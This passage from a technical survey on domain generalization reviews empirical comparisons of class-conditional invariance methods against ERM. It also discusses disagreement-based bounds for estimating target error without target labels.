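| Invariant risk minimisation | 53.7 → 59.9 | 72.6 → 76.0 | 54.6 → 56.9 |

Smoothing helps everywhere, though too much of it lowered accuracy on PACS. It helps the class-conditional method more than it helps ERM, but the gains for ERM show that smoothing can work without invariance. The theorem by Shui and colleagues doesn't explain these gains, since it gives no reason to prefer a smoother map in an ordinary network. A better explanation may be that mixing images from different sources resembles data augmentation, a connection they also draw.

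On the coloured digits, the class-conditional method helps least when colour relates to the label similarly in the sources but very differently in the target. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. Shape is a weaker clue because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. With the first two domains as sources, κ for colour is only 0.10 but Ψ is 0.80. The class-conditional method then scores 27.1% on the third domain, hardly better than ERM's 26.8% and far below chance. Its advantage is 2.5 points when the first domain is the target and 1.0 when the second is, and in both cases the link between colour and label differs strongly between the sources. This fits the theory, though the differences are small for five runs.

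Wang and colleagues studied variety with MixStyle, which combines the feature statistics of images from different sources to imitate new styles. They compared no mixing, mixing two sources (which they count as one extra domain) and mixing all three (which they count as three extra domains). Each figure is target accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Three domains | Four domains | Six domains |
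|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 62.3% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| PACS | 75.1% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

The benefit is large for digits, whose fonts and backgrounds differ greatly between datasets, and small for Office-Home. More mixing also increases augmentation of every kind, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the number of domains. They are still consistent with the argument that variety can expose features that agree only by accident.

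Wang and colleagues then added a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the sources' pooled features. For seven of the twelve targets, MixStyle and the penalty each reduced the error gap, and together they reduced it more than either did alone. The pattern was similar but less steady for an eighth target. On the photographs in PACS, the penalty increased both the gap and the training error. Wang and colleagues suspect that it removed information about the classes.

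The gap here is target error minus source training error, which makes it a poor measure of success for a penalty that can raise training error. A classifier with 2% training error and 30% target error has a gap of 28 points. If a penalty changed these to 10% and 35%, the gap would shrink to 25 points even though the classifier got worse. The penalty used in the experiment also ignores classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about class-conditional penalties.

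### Comparisons under equal tuning

Researchers who propose a method usually tune it carefully and may compare it with a weak version of ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test framework, DomainBed, to remove this advantage. The study tested nine methods, including the class-conditional adversarial network, on seven datasets. Each method got 20 random choices of settings for every target, and the whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

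They chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The table gives average target accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Data for choosing the settings | ERM | Class-conditional adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the sources | 67.0% | 66.1% |
| Each source held out in turn | 63.8% | 61.1% |
| Examples from the target | 68.9% | 68.7% |

The class-conditional method did not beat ERM on average under any of the three rules. It came closest when target labels were used, beating ERM by 3.5 points on coloured digits and 2.4 on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, but trailing on the other five datasets. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule.

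Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They say that their result does not refute earlier work, because competing methods might improve with similar care. Giving every method the same number of tuning trials may also favour ERM slightly, since it has fewer settings to choose than an adversarial method.

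Comparisons from 2026 still give mixed results. Yeom and colleagues list an average accuracy of 68.9% for ERM and 67.9% for the class-conditional adversarial network across PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs). They also report earlier results on five benchmarks where class frequencies are very uneven and differ between domains. The class-conditional network averages 75.6% on these, against 77.6% for ERM, even though a class-conditional penalty should have an advantage over a pooled one in this setting.

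Adding the class-wise alignment loss proposed by Yeom and colleagues to ERM raises accuracy on VLCS from 77.5% to 79.6%, and accuracy on the worst of the four targets from 64.3% to 66.9%. The complete method, which also simulates unseen domains during training and mixes features, reaches 81.0%. Yeom and colleagues report no measure of spread for this comparison. The loss also pushes each example away from the centres of other classes, so better class separation may account for some of the gain.

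*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* reran 23 existing methods under DomainBed's procedure with uneven class frequencies, including BoDA, the source of Yeom and colleagues' alignment loss. In the mildest of the three settings, BoDA beat ERM on VLCS (76.3% to 74.4%) but not on PACS (82.1% to 82.2%). The paper's new method reached 78.0% on VLCS and 85.7% on PACS.

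That new method includes a class-conditional penalty on predictions instead of features. The penalty pulls together the average predictions for the same class in different domains and pushes apart those for different classes. Removing it lowered accuracy on Office-Home from 49.0% to 47.9% in one setting and from 55.7% to 53.4% in another. Removing the part that separates individual examples of different classes lowered accuracy more, by 2.9 and 4.0 points.

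Most of these comparisons use ResNet-50, which is small by current standards. Large pretrained models may already be insensitive to some differences between domains, which would reduce the benefit of a penalty. They may also have more stable features, which would increase the benefit if the penalty selects them. Results from ResNet-50 cannot show which effect is larger.

### Whether the divergence predicts the error

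A bound far above the actual target error can still be useful if models with smaller bounds have smaller target errors. Testing this requires target labels, which benchmarks include.

Yeom and colleagues held out each VLCS domain in turn and, every ten training steps, measured the alignment loss on the target and the gap between target error and average source error. The correlation between the two was 0.694 over all steps and 0.708 after the first 200, so a linear relationship with one accounts for about half of the variance in the other.

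This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Measurements ten steps apart in the same run are not independent, so there is less data than the paper's tiny p-value implies. The alignment loss and the error also both change as training proceeds, which can produce a correlation on its own. Finally, the alignment loss is close to a classification loss, because it is high when a target example lies nearer to the centres of other classes than to the centres of its own, and a classifier is likely to misclassify such an example. Some correlation with error would therefore appear even if the distance between feature distributions had no separate effect.

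A stronger test would compare separately trained models with similar source risk and check whether those with lower Ψ also have lower target error. For each model, new discriminators could estimate Ψ from labelled target examples.

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* compares predicted class probabilities between the source and target domains for each class of Office-Home. Classes with small or negative margins tend to show larger differences between domains, though the paper gives no correlation coefficient. A negative margin already means that the classifier scores a wrong class above the correct one, so this pattern is not a separate prediction of error.

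Other measurements show that a large divergence does not always mean a large error. Wang and colleagues trained domain classifiers on ERM's features and found that the estimated divergence between sources stayed at its maximum throughout training. Any bound that adds this divergence is vacuous, yet their ERM baseline correctly classified 75.1% of unseen PACS images into seven classes. Because this divergence is computed over all classes together, the result counts against the older bounds more directly than against Theorem 6.A.

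The hospital benchmark provides a partial check of Theorem 6.A. ERM's accuracy is 22.9 points lower on the fifth hospital than on the training hospitals, with balanced classes in both, so Ψ must average at least 0.229 over those runs. Ψ could be much higher, and a value above 0.43 would make the bound exceed 0.5, the risk of guessing.

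## Checking target error without target labels

Calculating Ψ requires target labels. Collecting more unlabelled patches cannot replace them unless some assumption links the domains, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also notes. But we can use unlabelled patches to measure how often two classifiers disagree. If one classifier's target error rate is known, the disagreement rate bounds the other's target error.

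### Comparing with an invariant classifier

Wu and colleagues compare the classifier under test, h, with a reference classifier h_inv that uses only conditionally invariant features. In practice, h_inv comes from training with the class-conditional penalty. Their Theorem 12 assumes that there is no label shift between the source S and the target. For any h,

|[R_T(h) − R_S(h)] − [P_T(h ≠ h_inv) − P_S(h ≠ h_inv)]| ≤ 2R_S(h_inv).

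The change in the risk of h therefore differs from the change in its disagreement with h_inv by at most twice the source risk of h_inv. An analyst can estimate every term except R_T(h), so the inequality gives a range for it.

The theorem has a short proof:

1. On any example that h_inv classifies correctly, h is wrong exactly when the two classifiers disagree.
2. In each domain, the risk of h and the disagreement rate can therefore differ by at most the risk of h_inv.
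3. Because h_inv has the same error on each class in both domains, and the class frequencies match, R_T(h_inv) = R_S(h_inv).
4. Applying step 2 to the source and to the target, and subtracting, gives the theorem.

If h_inv is only approximately invariant, its target risk can exceed its source risk by up to the Ψ of its features, so the right-hand side becomes 2R_S(h_inv) + Ψ. Wu and colleagues add LΨ instead, because their longer proof treats each pair of true and predicted classes separately. With L = 10 classes and Ψ = 0.02, they add 0.20, while the shorter proof adds 0.02.

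Suppose h and h_inv each misclassify 5% of the source, and they disagree on 6% of the source and 60% of the target. By Theorem 12, the target risk of h is within 0.10 of 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.59, so it lies between 49% and 69%. We can therefore tell without target labels that h fails on the target, despite its 95% accuracy on the source.

Step 2 alone, applied to the target, puts the risk of h within 0.05 of the disagreement rate of 0.60, so between 0.55 and 0.65. The range from Step 2 always lies inside the one from Theorem 12, because using the source figures for h only loosens the bound. Under label shift, Step 2 still applies, but the margin becomes the source risk of h_inv computed with the target's importance weights. In the example, the risk of h rises by at least 0.50, so without label shift the Ψ of its own features must also be at least 0.50.

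With 10,000 unlabelled target patches, the measured disagreement is within about one percentage point of its true value at 95% confidence. This bound on sampling error has no complexity term as long as both classifiers are fixed before the check, so a method that trained on the unlabelled patches must be checked on fresh ones.

The older pooled bounds, which *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) rederives, use the best joint classifier as the reference. That classifier is unknown, so the bounds must allow for the largest change in disagreement between any two classifiers. An analyst who has h_inv can instead measure the disagreement directly.

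### Inputs on which the reference is confident

If the reference h_inv has 20% error, Theorem 12 gives a margin of 40 percentage points, which is nearly useless. Corollary 13 of Wu and colleagues therefore restricts every term to a set A of inputs on which h_inv is more accurate, such as those where it assigns a high probability to its predicted class.

The table shows how much this can help for an ideal classifier on the six stable features of the simulation with reversing features (design 3).

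| Most confident share of inputs | Error of the reference | Margin, Theorem 12 | Margin, step 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.9% | ±35.8 points | ±17.9 points |
| 75% | 10.8% | ±21.6 points | ±10.8 points |
| 50% | 5.6% | ±11.3 points | ±5.6 points |
| 25% | 2.3% | ±4.6 points | ±2.3 points |

The corollary is too general because it allows any subset A. Suppose that in the target, though not in the source, the dark patches are exactly those that h_inv gets wrong. The features of h_inv can still be conditionally invariant over all patches, yet its error on dark patches might go from 5% in the source to 100% in the target. If h is h_inv itself, the disagreement is always 0, and the corollary would limit the change in error to 10 points. The result holds if the invariant features alone determine whether an input belongs to A, as they do when A is defined by a confidence threshold.

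If a classifier agrees with h_inv everywhere on A, Corollary 14 bounds its target risk on A by three times the source risk of h_inv on A. The factor of three is unnecessary because two classifiers that agree everywhere on A have the same risk there.

Neither corollary bounds the error outside A, but errors inside A still count towards the overall target risk. If A contains half the target inputs and h misclassifies at least 60% of those in A, the overall target risk of h is at least 0.30.

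### Tests on simulated data and digits

Wu and colleagues tested the method on marginal matching, which can learn features that reverse the labels. They varied the strength of the matching and compared the true target accuracy with the upper bound from Theorem 12.

In design 3, where the reference was about 80% accurate, the limit was valid but far above the true accuracy. A rough calculation shows why. Marginal matching scored 93.5% on the source and 34.5% on the target. If its errors are independent of the reference's within each class, the two classifiers disagree on about 22% of the source and 60% of the target. Theorem 12 then limits target accuracy to 92%, which is too high to reveal the problem. Step 2 alone limits it to 58%.

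Restricting the comparison to confident inputs made the limit steadily more precise. At some matching strengths it fell below 50%, a sign that the classifier had reversed the labels.

On the rotated digits with a misleading white bar, the reference was more than 90% accurate on the source, and the limit was close to the true accuracy over the whole target. The limit also indicated that strong matching could make the network rely on the bar. Wu and colleagues suggest showing an expert the target images where the reference is confident but the other classifier disagrees. As they raised the confidence threshold, these digits became easier to read, so an expert could judge which classifier was right.

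But the reference for the digits was not invariant. Its accuracy was 99.4% on the sources and 89.1% on the target, although class frequencies hardly changed. If applied to the reference itself, Theorem 12 would give an upper limit of 1.8% on target error, but the actual error was 10.9%. The comparison didn't reveal this because it used only the lower limit, whereas someone would need the upper limit to declare a classifier safe.

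### The largest disagreement a critic can show

Other methods compare h with many check models instead of one. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) estimates target error as the largest disagreement between h and any model in a set trained to have domain-invariant features. The set has to contain a model with low target risk, but each unnecessary model can make the estimate too high.

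Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a single *critic* f to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. The *disagreement discrepancy* is

Δ(h, f) = P_T(h ≠ f) − P_S(h ≠ f).

If one labelling rule y* gives the correct class of every input in both domains, then R_T(h) = R_S(h) + Δ(h, y*) by definition. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic they find has at least as large a discrepancy as y*. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

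R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, f) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)),

where hats mark estimates from n_S source and n_T target examples. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples from each domain, the last term is 0.03. With only 68 target examples, as in some of their tests, it is 0.19.

They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. They argue that it is plausible because the critic is trained to make h look as bad as possible, while the true labelling rule wasn't chosen for that purpose. Unlike the HΔH-divergence, Δ fixes h as one of the two classifiers, so it ignores disagreements that don't involve h. But the result is only an upper bound, so it can't prove that a classifier has failed.

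The method works on Johansson and colleagues' square example. When h is "left means 1", the critic "top means 1" gives a bound of 1, which equals h's true risk.

The bound fails for the swapped normal distributions, where Δ is 0 for every critic, so the bound is 0.159 while the true risk is 0.841. Rosenfeld and Garg expect failures after domain-adversarial training, because a critic with discrepancy Δ gives a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. Training that prevents domain classifiers from doing well therefore keeps Δ small, even when the target error is large.

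### How often these bounds held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, including the tumour benchmark, with δ = 0.01. Their critics were linear and used either the network's last-layer features or its *logits*, the scores it gives to each class. Using logits restricts the critic, which tightens the bound but makes the assumption more likely to fail.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, try to make the bound less pessimistic. Where source and target inputs overlap, the critic has to agree with h on source examples and disagree with it on similar target examples, and in simulations this made it disagree more than necessary. They train a domain classifier to identify target examples that resemble the source, and give less weight to disagreement on those examples. This also assumes that, within the overlap, h errs no more often in the target than in the source.

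The table gives their results for both methods and for average thresholded confidence, which predicts accuracy from the network's confidence. "Held" is the share of cases in which the true accuracy was at least as high as predicted, and "gap" is the average distance between true and predicted accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Held, ordinary training | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
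|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 100% | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, logits | 98.9% | 15.3 | 75.0% | 8.8 |
| Mishra and Liu, features | 98.9% | 25.4 | 93.3% | 16.6 |
| Mishra and Liu, logits | 93.4% | 11.9 | 73.3% | 7.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.6% | 6.6 | 20.0% | 8.3 |

These bounds are far more informative than the vacuous ones that Breitholtz and Johansson calculated. Mishra and Liu's version is tighter in every column, but with logits it held in only 93.4% of cases after ordinary training, although it should hold in at least 99% at δ = 0.01. Both methods fail in about a quarter of cases with logits from domain-adversarial networks, as the theory predicts.

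A poorly trained critic also makes the bound too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that minimizing the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use to train critics can fail to find the largest disagreement when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and unrestricted critics. With ten classes, this happens on inputs whose source density is between about 56% and 100% of their target density. Minimizing the loss makes the critic agree with h on these inputs, although disagreeing would increase Δ.

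Their replacement loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the class that h predicts. This loss gave the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. When they altered half the target images to make the bound fail, it failed every time. With either loss, the bounds still failed more often than their guarantee allows when δ was small. The 130 combinations include domain-adversarial networks, which may explain some of these failures.

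*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses disagreement to define a goal for training. The goal is a classifier h whose target disagreement with every candidate f in a set is at most the source risk of f plus a small error ε. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to check this. For the candidate with the smallest joint error λ, the triangle inequality then gives

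R_T(h) ≤ P_T(h ≠ f) + R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ε + R_T(f) = λ + ε.

Compared with the older pooled bound, ε replaces both the source risk and the divergence, but the joint error remains.

### What the analyst still has to assume

When all the data come from one distribution, disagreement can certify a classifier. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) does this by comparing the classifier with a surrogate reference classifier that already has a tight guarantee. Under distribution shift, a guarantee for the reference classifier on the source does not bound its target error without a further condition. Theorem 12 uses the invariance of h_inv in the target as that condition.

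Source data can test only whether the reference is invariant among the sources. In the earlier example of three hospitals with the same scanner, suppose h and h_inv both rely on image sharpness. At the fourth hospital, which has a blurrier scanner, both might misclassify the same half of the patches and disagree on only 6%. If h_inv has a source risk of 5%, Step 2 would put the target risk of h between 1% and 11%, when it is about 50%. The correct margin includes the Ψ of the reference's features, which is at least 0.45 here.

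High disagreement is informative even without invariance. Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so

R_T(h) + R_T(h_inv) ≥ P_T(h ≠ h_inv)

for any two classifiers and any target. If they disagree on 60% of a new hospital's patches, one of them must misclassify at least 30%. Deciding which one takes either the invariance assumption or some labelled patches.
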